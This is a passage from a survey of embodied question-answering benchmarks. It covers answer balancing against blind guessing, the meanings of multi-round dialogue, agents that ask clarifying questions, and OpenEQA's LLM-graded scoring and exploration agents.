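### One question, two places

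IQUAD's blind scores suggest a remedy: build the dataset so that the question alone can't determine the answer. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset isn't enough. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of places that always contain dogs and never cats. If half the questions ask about dogs and half about cats, "yes" and "no" are equally common, but a blind model can learn to answer every question correctly.

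Their benchmark, PQB-EQA, instead balances the answers to each question by pairing it with two places where the correct answers differ. The system chooses between those two answers. The first question below comes from the benchmark and the second is invented. Suppose a blind model answers "yes" to the first with probability *p*, and "pig" to the second with probability *r*.

| Question | Place | Correct answer | Probability that the model is right |
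|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cobwebs on the houses to the southwest? | Village 1 | Yes | *p* |
| Are there cobwebs on the houses to the southwest? | Village 2 | No | 1 − *p* |
| Which animal is in the pen? | Farm 1 | Pig | *r* |
| Which animal is in the pen? | Farm 2 | Cow | 1 − *r* |

The model receives exactly the same text for both villages, so *p* has to be the same in both rows, and likewise for *r*. Its expected number of correct answers is

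*p* + (1 − *p*) + *r* + (1 − *r*) = 2

out of four, or 50%, whatever the values of *p* and *r*. Knowing that cobwebs are rare pushes *p* towards 0, which gains in Village 2 exactly what it loses in Village 1. Training on the benchmark doesn't help either, since the most a blind model can learn is that both answers are equally common. In terms of EmbodiedQA's entropy filter, every question has the maximum value of 1.

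Shelton and colleagues built 312 places in the video game Minecraft, including towns, caves, deserts and mansions. They collected the questions by recording paid players who had to exchange information in cooperative games. The final dataset has 424 combinations of question, place and answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o on it with and without screenshots:

| GPT-4o | All questions | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
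|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.7% | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| With screenshots from a human player's route | 82.7% | 79.6% | 86.1% |

The text-only score is not significantly different from chance. It is slightly above 50% only because the model sometimes changed its answer when a question appeared a second time. The 32-point gap between the two rows is about five times the gap on OpenEQA. Shelton and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison on EQA v1 because they had no access to the SUNCG houses.

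The 82.7% assumes perfect navigation, because a person had already chosen where to go and what to look at. It shows that a system with the right views can answer the questions, but not that GPT-4o could find those views. PQB-EQA also can't test free-form answers, because pairing the answers required multiple choice.

Balancing means the agent needs some information about the place, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent has to move. Shelton and colleagues checked this separately by logging the actions of human players, who took an average of 279 per question and needed none in only three recordings.

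A system might also infer the answer from its starting view and the type of place, for example that a desert probably has no pigs. *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for drones, documents this kind of guess. It gave a model only the first image and flagged the questions the model answered correctly, some of them by using the surroundings to rule out unlikely options. It kept such questions if human reviewers judged that answering them properly still required moving.

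Researchers who can edit the scene can get the same contrast from a single room. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026) keeps the question fixed but removes the keyboards from a room or moves a lamp below a table, which reverses the correct answer. The paper's own model, HORN, changed its answer to match in all three examples the researchers selected.

### Instructions against guessing

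In *ERQA-Plus*, Yang and Fernando (2026) tried to prevent guessing by controlling how the questions were written and screened, rather than by pairing them. Their benchmark has 1,766 multiple-choice questions about 711 still images, most of them from ERQA, an earlier robotics benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the questions, Gemini 3 Pro graded them from 0 to 10, and GPT-4o revised the weak ones. They instructed GPT-4o to keep visual clues out of the wording and Gemini to look for questions that a system could answer by exploiting language bias.

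The best model tested, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 83.4%, and RoboBrain2.5-8B, a smaller model trained for robotics, scored 80.8%. Yang and Fernando report no text-only score, so we can't tell how much of the 83.4% comes from the images. One question is about the likely purpose of the smaller tap on the left, and the options are soap, filtered water, spraying and temperature control. Someone who knows kitchens might well choose the correct answer, filtered water, without seeing the photograph.

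Gemini's grading is weak protection against such questions, because its grades had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of human reviewers on a sample of 300.

Yang and Fernando also cite RoboBrain's lead on questions about the order of events, 73.3% to 46.7%, as evidence that robotics training can make up for a model's smaller size. Judging by the percentages, this category has only 15 questions, so the lead amounts to four answers.

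### When a good guess is a skill

A possible objection to this balancing is that a household robot should be good at guessing. Das and colleagues list common sense among the skills that EmbodiedQA requires, and Francis and colleagues mention knowing that food is often in the fridge, which could help a robot decide where to look for milk.

The objection is right about searching. An agent that heads for the garage because cars are usually there will still see the car before it names the colour. Balancing the answers doesn't penalise this strategy, because the car can be in the garage in both houses and differ only in colour.

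The same sort of knowledge becomes a shortcut when an agent uses it instead of looking. Someone who asks what color the sofa is wants to know about that particular sofa, so answering "brown" because sofas are usually brown doesn't help them. Shelton and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue robot asked what is behind a concrete slab. An answer based on what is usually behind concrete slabs would be useless.

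When its view is unclear, an agent may have to combine what it sees with what is usual. Suppose that 80% of sofas are brown and 20% are red, and that the agent sees a sofa in poor light. If the image is ten times as likely to come from a red sofa as from a brown one, the odds of red are (0.2 / 0.8) × 10 = 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. The agent has used its prior knowledge properly because the image could change its answer, whereas a blind model would answer "brown" whatever was in the room.

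The source of the knowledge also matters. Brown and colleagues distinguish shortcuts based on knowledge of the world from shortcuts based on a dataset's statistics. A model that estimates a fridge's height from the usual size of fridges would do reasonably well in a real kitchen, but answering "2" to every counting question is useless outside the benchmark. Much of the success of blind models on EQA v1 may come from dataset statistics. Thomason and colleagues found that "grey" was the answer to half the questions about the colour of a bathtub, which probably reflects the design tool's bathtubs more than real ones.

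Designers can also choose questions where the usual answer is wrong. *Flame3D* (2026) advises against asking the colour of an ordinary door, since a language model can guess it, and recommends asking about an unusually coloured or transparent one. But if a benchmark contained only exceptions, a model could learn to avoid the usual answer. Pairing a usual case with an unusual one prevents both shortcuts.

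However, a score on a balanced test doesn't predict how often a robot would be right in ordinary homes, where the usual answer is correct more than half the time. Measuring that accuracy requires a separate test on homes as people furnish them.

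## What multi-round means in these benchmarks

Researchers call many benchmarks multi-round or multi-turn, but the terms have at least four meanings, which differ in what repeats and what the system has to remember.

| Meaning | What repeats | What the system must remember | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps | Actions and observations, for one question | What it has seen during the search | EmbodiedQA, IQA |
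| Several questions | Questions, after one exploration | What it saw before it knew the questions | EXCALIBUR |
| Connected questions | Questions that refer back to earlier ones | The earlier questions and answers | Visual Dialog, CLEVR-Dialog |
| An agent that asks | Questions from the agent to a person | The person's replies | Vision-and-Dialog Navigation |

Shuffling the questions can show whether they are connected. If an agent explores a house and then answers separate questions about it, the answer to question *i* is *f*(*q*ᵢ, *x*₁, …, *x*_T), where *q*ᵢ is the question and *x*₁, …, *x*_T are the agent's observations, so changing the order changes no correct answer. If the questions are connected, the answer also depends on the earlier questions and answers. For example, "What colour is it?" can't be answered if it comes first, because nothing has established what "it" is.

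### One question per episode

EmbodiedQA and IQA are multi-round only in that an agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps per episode. Each episode has one question and one answer. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) classifies both benchmarks as a single question with a changing view, and Visual Dialog and CLEVR-Dialog as a two-sided dialogue about an unchanging picture.

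*Interactive Question Answering Systems*, a 2024 review by Biancofiore, Deldjoo and colleagues, distinguishes stateless systems from stateful ones. A stateless system treats each question on its own, while a stateful one keeps earlier questions and answers as context. If a user asks who wrote *The Lord of the Rings* and then "When did he write it?", a stateless system can't tell what "he" and "it" refer to.

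By this definition, EmbodiedQA and IQA agents are stateless between questions, even though HIMN, the agent built for IQA, keeps a map while it answers each one. Reusing that map for the next question would be harmful in IQA, because each question comes with its own arrangement of objects. "Interactive" in IQA means that the agent interacts with cabinets and fridges, while in the review it means that the system interacts with the person asking.

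EXCALIBUR's agent explores a house before it gets a series of questions about the house, so its memory must last beyond a single question. ActSpace-Bench, another benchmark for agents that explore, also has several questions per exploration.

### Dialogue about a photograph

*Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) introduced VisDial, a dataset of connected questions collected by pairing online workers in a live chat. One worker saw a photograph and its caption. The other saw only the caption and asked questions to imagine the scene. Each chat had ten question-answer pairs, and the researchers analysed chats about some 123,000 photographs.

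Because the questioner can't see the photograph, VisDial avoids VQA's bias towards "yes". In VisDial, 47% of yes/no answers are "yes", compared with 61% in VQA.

The dialogues appear to depend heavily on memory, because pronouns such as "she" or "it" occur in 38% of the questions and 98% of the dialogues, but in only 9% of VQA questions. In the test, a system receives the photograph, the caption, the dialogue so far and a new question, and ranks 100 candidate answers. The dialogue so far contains the human answers, not the system's own, so a mistake in one round doesn't affect the next.

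Access to the dialogue made little difference. One of the 2016 models ranked the human answer first for 41.2% of questions when given only the question, 43.3% when also given the photograph, and 43.8% when given the dialogue as well. The best model, which looked up relevant earlier rounds, reached 45.6%.

Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, found one reason. They showed workers the photograph and a single question without the earlier dialogue, and asked whether they could answer. The 885 questions on which at least two of three workers agreed divided as follows:

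| Workers' judgement | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Can answer confidently from the photograph | 67.1% |
| Need the earlier dialogue | 11.0% |
| Can answer by using common sense | 10.6% |
| Can only guess | 6.7% |
| Can't tell, or the question isn't relevant | 4.6% |

A pronoun often refers to nothing that came before, as in "Is it sunny?", so counting pronouns overstates how connected the questions are. On the whole validation set, one of Agarwal and colleagues' models scored 71.3 out of 100 on the main ranking measure, and a version without the dialogue scored 70.8. On the 97 questions for which workers needed the dialogue, the model scored 62.9 with it and 58.7 without it. The dialogue helps where people need it, but the whole set has too few such questions to show this clearly.

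### "It" and "the other one"

*CLEVR-Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2019) contains generated dialogues in which most questions depend on earlier rounds. It reuses CLEVR's images, whose scene graphs allow a program to write both sides of a conversation. One simulated speaker has the complete scene graph, opens with a caption and answers the questions. The other asks the questions, knowing only the caption at first, and adds each answer to a partial scene graph.

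The program generates every question from the partial graph alone. It can't generate a question about a green object's material before the questioner has learned that the object exists, and it doesn't generate questions about colours the questioner already knows. It drafts many continuations, selects mainly those that require the history, and limits questions that stand alone to under 20%. The dataset has five ten-round dialogues for each of 85,000 images, or 4.25 million questions.

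Suppose a scene contains, from left to right, a small yellow cube, a large blue sphere, a small green cylinder and a large red sphere. The caption is "A cylinder stands to the right of a blue sphere", where "to the right" means immediately to the right. An invented dialogue using the dataset's question types could go like this:

| Round | Question | What the system must work out from the history | Answer |
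|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What colour is that cylinder? | The caption mentions the cylinder | Green |
| 2 | If there is a thing to its right, what colour is it? | "Its" refers to the cylinder | Red |
| 3 | What is its size? | "Its" now refers to the red thing | Large |
| 4 | What about the earlier cylinder? | Which cylinder, and that the question is about size | Small |
| 5 | How many other objects are in the picture? | Everything mentioned so far: the cylinder, the blue sphere and the red thing | 1 |

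Coreference resolution means working out that two phrases refer to the same thing. To resolve "it", the system usually has to remember only the most recently mentioned object. For "the earlier cylinder", it has to look back two rounds, to when the cylinder was last mentioned. Across the dataset, this distance ranges from 1 to 10 rounds and averages 3.2. To interpret "other", the system needs a list of everything mentioned so far. If the list omitted the blue sphere, which only the caption mentions, the system would answer "2" in round 5.

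The best model in 2019, which had a component dedicated to finding earlier objects, scored 68.0%. A model that saw only the question scored 40.3%, and choosing at random among suitable answers scored 33.4%. Kottur and colleagues plotted accuracy against the distance to the earlier mention, but their figure for the drop combines all distances. The best model was at least 30 points less accurate on questions with a reference to resolve than on questions without one.

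The same model did badly on questions that depend on the whole dialogue history, like the one in round 5. A network that read the dialogue round by round scored 20 points higher on these questions. Finding one earlier object and keeping track of all the earlier ones seem to be different skills.

A year later, *Reasoning Over History* (Shah, Mehri and Srinivasan, 2020) reached 98.25%. Most of the gain came from placing the preceding dialogue in front of each question, which raised the network's score from 65.9% to 98.08%. Resolving references in this toy world was nearly a solved problem for models given the transcript.

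The 65.9% accuracy also raises concerns about how well the dataset represents real dialogue, according to Shah and colleagues. If at most 20% of the questions stand alone and the network got all of those right, it must have answered at least (65.9 − 20) / 80 = 57% of the history-dependent questions correctly without any history. Some of these were probably lucky guesses. Others may have needed no history in practice, since "that cylinder" is clear when the picture has only one cylinder.

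### When the agent asks the questions

An agent has a reason to ask for clarification when a request could mean more than one thing. Biancofiore and colleagues call this disambiguation. In one of their examples, a user learns that Apple had three founders and asks "When was he born?", so the system has to ask which founder the user means.

EmbodiedQA agents never face ambiguous questions, because the program that generates the questions rejects them. Thomason and colleagues separate ambiguity from underspecification, and call a request underspecified if it doesn't describe the route. For example, "What colour is the car?" is underspecified but unambiguous when the house has one car. AbstainEQA does include questions with missing details, and tests whether agents decline to answer them.

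In Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN), a dataset by Thomason and colleagues, two people look for a room together. The Navigator gets a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", in a Matterport3D house where two to four rooms contain that object. The Navigator walks through the house and can stop at any time to type a question. The partner sees the same view, along with the next five steps of the shortest route, and replies in words.

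The researchers collected 2,050 dialogues in 83 houses. On average, a dialogue had three exchanges and 82 words, and the Navigator took 25 steps, compared with 17 for the shortest route. In about 5% of dialogues, the Navigator found the room by luck without asking anything.

Thomason and colleagues also checked 100 of the dialogues by hand. In 14%, a remark such as "You were there briefly but left" made sense only to a listener who knew where the Navigator had been. Only 3.5% contained a remark that depended on an earlier exchange. As in VisDial, people referred back to distant parts of the conversation less often than a benchmark on connected questions might suggest, though they did refer to places the Navigator had been.

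The benchmark built on these dialogues gives an agent the hint and the human dialogue so far, and scores it on how many metres closer to the goal it gets, but does not test its ability to ask questions. *RMM* (2020), which trained agents to play both roles, points out that the CVDN release has no evaluation for interactive dialogue.

TEACh (2021) brought this kind of dialogue to household tasks that involve handling objects, from making coffee to preparing breakfast. It has more than 3,000 conversations between two people, a Commander who knows the task and a Follower who carries it out in a simulated home. The Follower can ask for information while working.

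### Scoring the questions separately

*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) introduces QAsk-Nav, in which an agent must find a particular object, such as one bed among several, from a description that may also fit others. The agent can both move and ask questions, and a failure may come from either, so QAsk-Nav scores the two separately.

In the question-asking test, the model does not move. It reads a description of the target and sees one picture at a time. For each picture, it can ask a question about the target or decide whether the picture shows the target. A second model, which has a photograph of the target, answers the questions. All the pictures except the last are distractors, which the researchers made by editing details such as the colour of a sofa or a plant beside it. One wrong decision ends the episode.

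| Model | Correct decisions | Episodes with every decision correct | Questions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.74 |
| AIUTA, an earlier system for this task | 30.3% | 19.9% | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32.1% | 27.6% | 0.12 |
| Light-CoNav, Zorzi and colleagues' own model | 45.1% | 33.2% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 89.4% | 0.96 |

The share of episodes with every decision correct is a more trustworthy score than the share of correct decisions. A model that always answered "not the target" would get three out of four decisions right in an episode with three distractors, which would beat every model in the table except Gemini. But it would never get a whole episode right, because every episode ends with the target.

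Zorzi and colleagues treat fewer questions as better, but that can reward a model for not asking when it should. When the description was only a category, such as "bed", Light-CoNav completed 3% of episodes correctly and AIUTA 28%. With the most detailed description, such as "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand", Light-CoNav completed 54% and AIUTA 13%. Light-CoNav is good at comparing a picture with a full description, but it tends to decide immediately when the description is vague, which is when a question would help most. Gemini, by far the best, asked roughly one question per picture.

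The navigation test puts agents in scanned homes and gives them 500 steps to get within 25 centimetres of the target. With objects not seen in training, Light-CoNav succeeded in 9.6% of episodes, AIUTA in 7.8%, and the best agent that couldn't ask questions in 4.6%. With familiar kinds of object described in new words, an agent that never asked questions did best, at 15.9%. Zorzi and colleagues did not run Gemini on this test, but for the small models they did run, navigating to the right object is clearly harder than judging pictures of it.

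### What a question is worth

*VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines asking and moving in one task and varies the number of questions. The task, interactive instance goal navigation, starts with a request such as "Search for the chair" in a house with many chairs, only one of which is the target. The agent can ask about the target's attributes, ask for directions, or ask whether the chair in front of it is the right one.

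GPT-4o and a set of fixed rules supply the replies. If the agent asks for the way, it gets directions for the next four metres of the shortest path. If it asks "Is this it?", the reply is "yes" only when the target is in the centre of the view and within three metres.

Huang and colleagues ran their trained agent on 500 test episodes with different limits on questions:

| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
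|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 15.4% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Their measure of the value of dialogue, mean success progress, is the average gain over asking nothing:

(0.4 + 3.2 + 2.6 + 2.8 + 4.8) / 5 = 2.76 points

An agent that improves with fewer questions scores higher than one that needs all five for the same improvement. Allowing only one question barely helped, because the agent usually asked about an attribute at the start and had no question left when it found a candidate. Even when allowed five, it asked fewer than two on average, about as many as in its training data.

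The researchers then had people take over each role in 100 of the episodes.

| Who searched | Who answered | Success rate | Exchanges per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 93% | 2.0 |
| Person | GPT-4o and rules | 91% | 9.7 |
| Trained agent | Person | 16% | 1.5 |
| Trained agent | GPT-4o and rules | 17% | 1.7 |

About 73% of the agent's failures on the vague requests came from not recognising the target when it was nearby or from stopping at another object of the same kind. Questions helped more with finding the way, reducing the number of episodes in which the agent never got near the target from 89 to 71. A human answerer did not help the agent, so the quality of the answers wasn't what held it back. Vagueness wasn't the main obstacle either, since the agent still succeeded only 25.0% of the time when Huang and colleagues gave it a complete description of the target and also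 allowed questions.

Some human pairs failed because the partners took the same phrase to mean different things. In one case, the searcher asked whether the stairs were in front of them and the partner said yes, but the two were looking at different stairs in the same view. CLEVR-Dialog's generator rules out such misunderstandings because it tracks which object each phrase refers to.

Success rates also don't show whether an agent's questions led it to the target. Wang and Mahjoubfar (2026) test this in *AMIGO*, a benchmark that involves no movement. A model can ask up to 20 yes/no questions to find which dress a user has secretly chosen from a gallery of similar ones. A correct guess counts as verified only if the replies had ruled out every other dress. Even with perfectly chosen questions, a model may need five to isolate one dress among 26, because the less helpful reply to each question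 leaves at least half of the candidates. Wang and Mahjoubfar found that models sometimes guess correctly without enough evidence.

### Handling things, connected questions and memory together

No benchmark appears to combine physical interaction, connected questions and memory across questions. EXCALIBUR comes close, since its agent lifts objects and has to remember a house through 20 questions, but those questions don't build on one another. TEACh includes object handling and dialogue, but it tests whether agents can carry out household tasks, not whether they can answer a series of questions about the home. In QAsk-Nav and VL-LN Bench, the agent moves and asks questions but never handles objects, and the episode ends once it settles on a target. Visual Dialog and CLEVR-Dialog have connected questions, but only about static images.

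Combining the three would be harder than solving each one separately. Suppose a person asks a household robot "Is there a pan in the cupboard?", then "Is it heavier than the one on the stove?", and then "Would the other one fit where it was?" The robot opens the cupboard, takes out the pan and lifts both. By the third question, the first pan is on the counter, and "where it was" refers to a place the pan is no longer in. From a transcript, which was enough for CLEVR-Dialog, the robot could work out which pan the person means, but not how much room there was in the cupboard or where it had put the first pan down.

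## Remembering a place and exploring it

A robot that has already explored a house may be able to answer "Where did I leave my keys?" from memory, while one that has just arrived has to go and look. OpenEQA, the 2024 benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues, tests both situations. In its episodic-memory setting, a system answers from a recorded tour, and in its active setting, it has to explore the building first.

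### Recorded tours and live exploration

The recording is a series of colour images, each with depth measurements and the camera's position. The system can't move or request another view. Majumdar and colleagues had smart glasses in mind, since these record what the wearer sees but can't move on their own to search for anything.

In the active setting, the system receives a starting position in a simulator instead of a recording and chooses its own actions, as in EmbodiedQA. A home robot would be in this situation if someone asked whether there were any canned tomatoes left. OpenEQA's agents can move but can't open the pantry door. *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) follows OpenEQA's definition of the active setting but extends it to agents that handle objects.

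Two question sets, ScanQA and SQA3D, asked about scans of real rooms before OpenEQA did, but they do not let the system explore. SQA3D focuses on situated reasoning, where the answer depends on where in the room one is. Majumdar and colleagues class both as having a fixed vocabulary of answers, whereas OpenEQA accepts any wording. *Episodic Memory Question Answering* (2022) is a closer forerunner of OpenEQA's memory setting. Its system also goes through a recorded tour, but answers by marking the object on a floor plan.

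OpenEQA's tours come from two sources. About two thirds of the questions (1,079 of 1,636) are about tours from ScanNet, a collection of videos that people made while scanning bedrooms, offices and other rooms with a depth camera. OpenEQA uses only the first 30 seconds of each video.

The other 557 questions concern 63 homes from HM3D, which supplies scans but no videos. For each home, Majumdar and colleagues used a program to pick two points joined by a route that bends and is more than 10 metres long, move a camera along the route and turn it to look around every metre. They then discarded tours in which the camera faced a wall for long stretches.

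Only the HM3D homes can be loaded into the simulator, so the 557 questions about them make up the whole active setting. These questions also appear in the memory setting. The active agent starts where the tour started. Since the tour shows enough to answer the question, the agent should be able to find the answer by exploring.

### Seven kinds of question

Majumdar and colleagues first had people watch tours and ask questions as if they were using an AI assistant. The questions fell into seven categories, and the final dataset has 213 to 263 in each.

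| Category | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | What is left of the kitchen pass-through? | A bicycle |
| Object localisation | Where is the checkers board? | Entryway table |
| Attribute recognition | What colour is the kitchen backsplash? | Black |
| Object state recognition | Is the microwave door propped open? | No |
| Spatial understanding | Can another cookie jar fit on the cookie jar shelf? | Yes |
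| Functional reasoning | Where can I store the house key? | The lockbox on the door |
| World knowledge | Does this house have forced air heating? | No |

Eight AI researchers watched each tour and wrote two questions per category. Two other people then watched the same tour and either answered each question or marked it as ambiguous or unanswerable. A question was dropped if either of them rejected it. A localisation question such as "Where is the toaster?" has several good answers, such as "to the right of the stove" and "to the left of the fridge", so each localisation question has five reference answers from three people.

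This procedure produces more natural questions than EmbodiedQA's templates do, but no program can confirm that a question has only one reasonable answer, and nobody balanced the answers to make guessing harder.

### Grading answers in free wording

EmbodiedQA agents chose answers from a fixed list, so a computer could check them by comparing strings. OpenEQA has to accept different wordings of the same answer, such as "two microwaves" and "a pair of microwave ovens", so Majumdar and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers. It receives the question, the reference answers and the system's answer, and returns a whole number from 1 (completely different) to 5 (a perfect match). One example in its instructions asks who is standing at the table and gives the answer "Jessica" a 3 when the reference answer is "woman".

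The score, LLM-Match, rescales the grades to run from 0 to 100 and averages them. With *σ*ᵢ for the grade on question *i* and *N* for the number of questions, it is

LLM-Match = (1/*N*) Σ (*σ*ᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%

A grade of 5 becomes 100, a 3 becomes 50 and a 1 becomes 0. An LLM-Match of 50% can therefore mean that half the answers got a 5 and the rest got a 1, or that every answer got a 3.

The active setting has a second score for efficiency. If *p*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent took and *l*ᵢ the number in the reference path, it is

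Efficiency = (1/*N*) Σ (*σ*ᵢ − 1)/4 × *l*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) × 100%

This adapts SPL (success weighted by path length), a standard measure in navigation research, by putting the grade in place of success. Three invented questions, each with a reference path of 80 steps, show how it works:

| Grade | Credit for the answer | Agent's steps | Path factor | Credit after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
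| 5 | 100 | 160 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 0 |

The LLM-Match for these three is 50%, and the efficiency is 33.3%. A path twice the reference length halves the credit, while a shorter one does not increase it. Efficiency can't exceed 100% under the formula Majumdar and colleagues use, because the path factor never goes above 1, although they remark that it could in theory because the reference paths are not the shortest possible.

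The reference path is the recorded tour, which the program generated before anyone wrote a question. An agent can therefore wander for as long as the whole tour took and still receive full credit, even if the answer was in the next room.

### How far the grader agrees with people

To check GPT-4's grading, Majumdar and colleagues took 300 answers, 100 each from a language model that was given no images, GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) and people. Four judges graded them without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between the human and GPT-4 grades was 0.909, where 1 means both ranked the answers in the same order. The judges' grades correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.93.

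That sample makes agreement fairly easy, because it mixes many poor answers from the blind model with many good ones from people. On the 100 GPT-4V answers alone, the correlation was 0.88. Rewording the grader's instructions made little difference, with correlations of at least 0.95 between versions. Changing the model mattered much more, as grades from GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.61 with the human ones, and grades from LLaMA-2, an open model, 0.63. Majumdar and colleagues recommended using only GPT-4, so scores from other graders can't safely be compared with theirs.

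A grader can also have a high rank correlation and still be consistently a little generous. That bias matters more when judging how close a system is to human performance than when comparing two systems.

### The scores in 2024

Majumdar and colleagues tested models without special training for the task. Some language models received only the question, while others also received text descriptions of the tour, either captions of individual images or a scene graph of the detected objects. GPT-4V received the images themselves, 50 in the memory setting and 75 in the active one.

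| System | Memory setting | Active setting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, question only | 28.3% | 29.0% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4, question only | 33.5% | 35.5% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4 with a scene graph (ConceptGraphs) | 36.5% | 34.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 43.6% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4V with images | 49.6% | 41.8% | 7.5% |
| People | 86.8% | 85.1% | Not applicable |

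The blind models did well because many homes are alike. When asked for the colour of a staircase railing, GPT-4 guessed "brown" and was often right. The gap between blind models and GPT-4V varied widely by category. In the memory setting, images raised the score on object recognition from 15.4% to 43.4%, but on spatial understanding only from 31.4% to 33.6%. People scored 86.7% on spatial understanding. On functional questions, such as how to cool down a room, GPT-4 scored 52.2% without images and GPT-4V scored 57.4% with them.

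Scene graphs helped little with spatial questions, even though they contain the objects' coordinates. When Majumdar and colleagues deleted the coordinates and sizes from one type of scene graph, overall scores hardly changed, so the models were not using them.

The scores in the table include blind guesses, because when a system declined to answer, Majumdar and colleagues substituted the answer that the corresponding language model gave without images. The GPT-4 systems that worked from captions or scene graphs declined 36% to 55% of the memory questions. Without the substitution, GPT-4 with captions dropped from 43.6% to 29.3%, and GPT-4 with the ConceptGraphs scene graph from 36.5% to 18.5%. GPT-4V declined only 12% of the time, and its score fell by about three points.

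The human score in the active column, 85.1%, comes from participants who watched the recorded tours and answered from them. It is also their memory-setting score on the HM3D questions. Presumably nobody measured how well people do when they have to find their own way, so the figure is a target for answering with the right views, not for exploring.

In the 2024 active results, the agents did not use the question to guide their exploration either. They moved towards frontiers, the edges between the parts of the building they had seen and the parts they hadn't, and the models then answered from the images collected. Efficiency was below 8% because the agents covered far more ground than the tour had. Majumdar and colleagues expected this and left it to others to improve exploration.

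### Exploring with the question in mind

In *3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the question guides the search. The agent keeps memory snapshots of places it has seen and frontier snapshots, which are glimpses of places it hasn't entered. At each decision, GPT-4o uses both to either pick a frontier to walk towards or answer from a memory snapshot.

A long search produces too many pictures to show GPT-4o at once, so the agent keeps as few as it can while still covering every object it has detected. If it has seen a bed, a lamp, a sofa and a television, it first looks for one image that shows all four. If there is none, it splits the objects into two groups by their position on the floor, perhaps the bed and lamp in one and the sofa and television in the other, and looks for an image of each group. It repeats this until every group has an image, called a snapshot. GPT-4o then names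 the kinds of object that matter for the question, and the agent leaves out the snapshots that contain none of them. On average, the agent reduced about 40 camera views to 11 snapshots and showed GPT-4o about three of them.

Yang and colleagues reported an LLM-Match of 52.6% and an efficiency of 42.0% on 184 of the 557 questions. This subset comes from the OpenEQA paper, in which Majumdar and colleagues ran GPT-4V on only 184 active questions because their access to the model was limited. Later researchers used the same subset to save money, but their tables often list its results beside scores from the full set.

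MetaNav, which Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Stop Wandering*, is designed to stop agents from going back and forth between the same few places. It scores each frontier by

utility = *α* × relevance − *β* × distance − *γ* × revisiting penalty

GPT-4o supplies the relevance. The penalty is larger for frontiers near places the agent has recently visited, and it fades over time. After choosing a frontier, the agent moves towards it for up to three steps before querying GPT-4o again. If the unexplored space hardly shrinks for several steps in a row, GPT-4o reviews the recent moves and writes down what to avoid and what to try instead.

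Lyu and colleagues report an LLM-Match of 58.3% and an efficiency of 45.5%, but not whether they used 184 questions or all 557.

| System | Questions | LLM-Match | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 557 | 35.5% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 557 | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| 3D-Mem | 557 | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 184 | 35.9% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4V with images | 184 | 41.8% | 7.5% |
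| Explore-EQA, an earlier exploring agent | 184 | 46.9% | 23.4% |
| ConceptGraphs with frontier snapshots | 184 | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| 3D-Mem | 184 | 52.6% | 42.0% |
| MetaNav | Not stated | 58.3% | 45.5% |

Scores on the same number of questions can be compared. 3D-Mem is the only system with scores on both the full set of 557 questions and the 184-question subset. Its LLM-Match is almost the same on both, but its efficiency is four points higher on the subset. A new agent's efficiency on the subset therefore shouldn't be compared with a figure from the full set.

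The small subset also makes the scores less precise. Majumdar and colleagues estimated a standard error of 3.2 points for GPT-4V's score on the 184 questions, compared with about 1.8 for systems tested on all 557. MetaNav's lead of 5.7 points over 3D-Mem could therefore be partly luck, even if both used the subset. Lyu and colleagues tested each component's contribution on GOAT-Bench, a benchmark for finding objects, so it isn't clear which part of MetaNav helps it answer questions. They also appear to have copied their baselines from 3D-Mem's tables, and they swapped the scores of Explore-EQA and ConceptGraphs in the GOAT-Bench table.

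The benchmark accounts for part of the remaining gap between these agents and people. To "Where can I get a drink of water?", 3D-Mem answered "the sink", but the reference answer was the water dispenser in the fridge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several such questions are vague. They also list real failures. The model received images of only 360 by 360 pixels, too coarse for small objects, and the object detector mistook a cloth rack for a ladder, so the system suggested using a ladder to reach the wine glasses. Their agent also couldn't handle buildings with several floors, though many questions require visiting more than one.

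The efficiency scores don't carry over to other benchmarks. According to *Prune Then Plan Step Level Calibration* (2026), no OpenEQA question has its answer within 10 metres of the start, whereas about 80% of EXPRESS-Bench questions do, and a better search strategy has less to gain over short distances. *Beyond the Destination* (2025), the EXPRESS-Bench paper, also criticises some datasets because models can answer their questions without exploring.

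Both 3D-Mem and MetaNav ran on GPT-4o, so their scores show how much an old model gained from better search strategies. The closest equivalent for a current model uses different questions. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) includes a set of 150 questions in Habitat-GS, and the agent FAST-EQA, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 55.33% of them correctly. This score isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because answers get no partial credit and an agent that fails to stop in time scores zero.

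### Frontier models and the recorded tours

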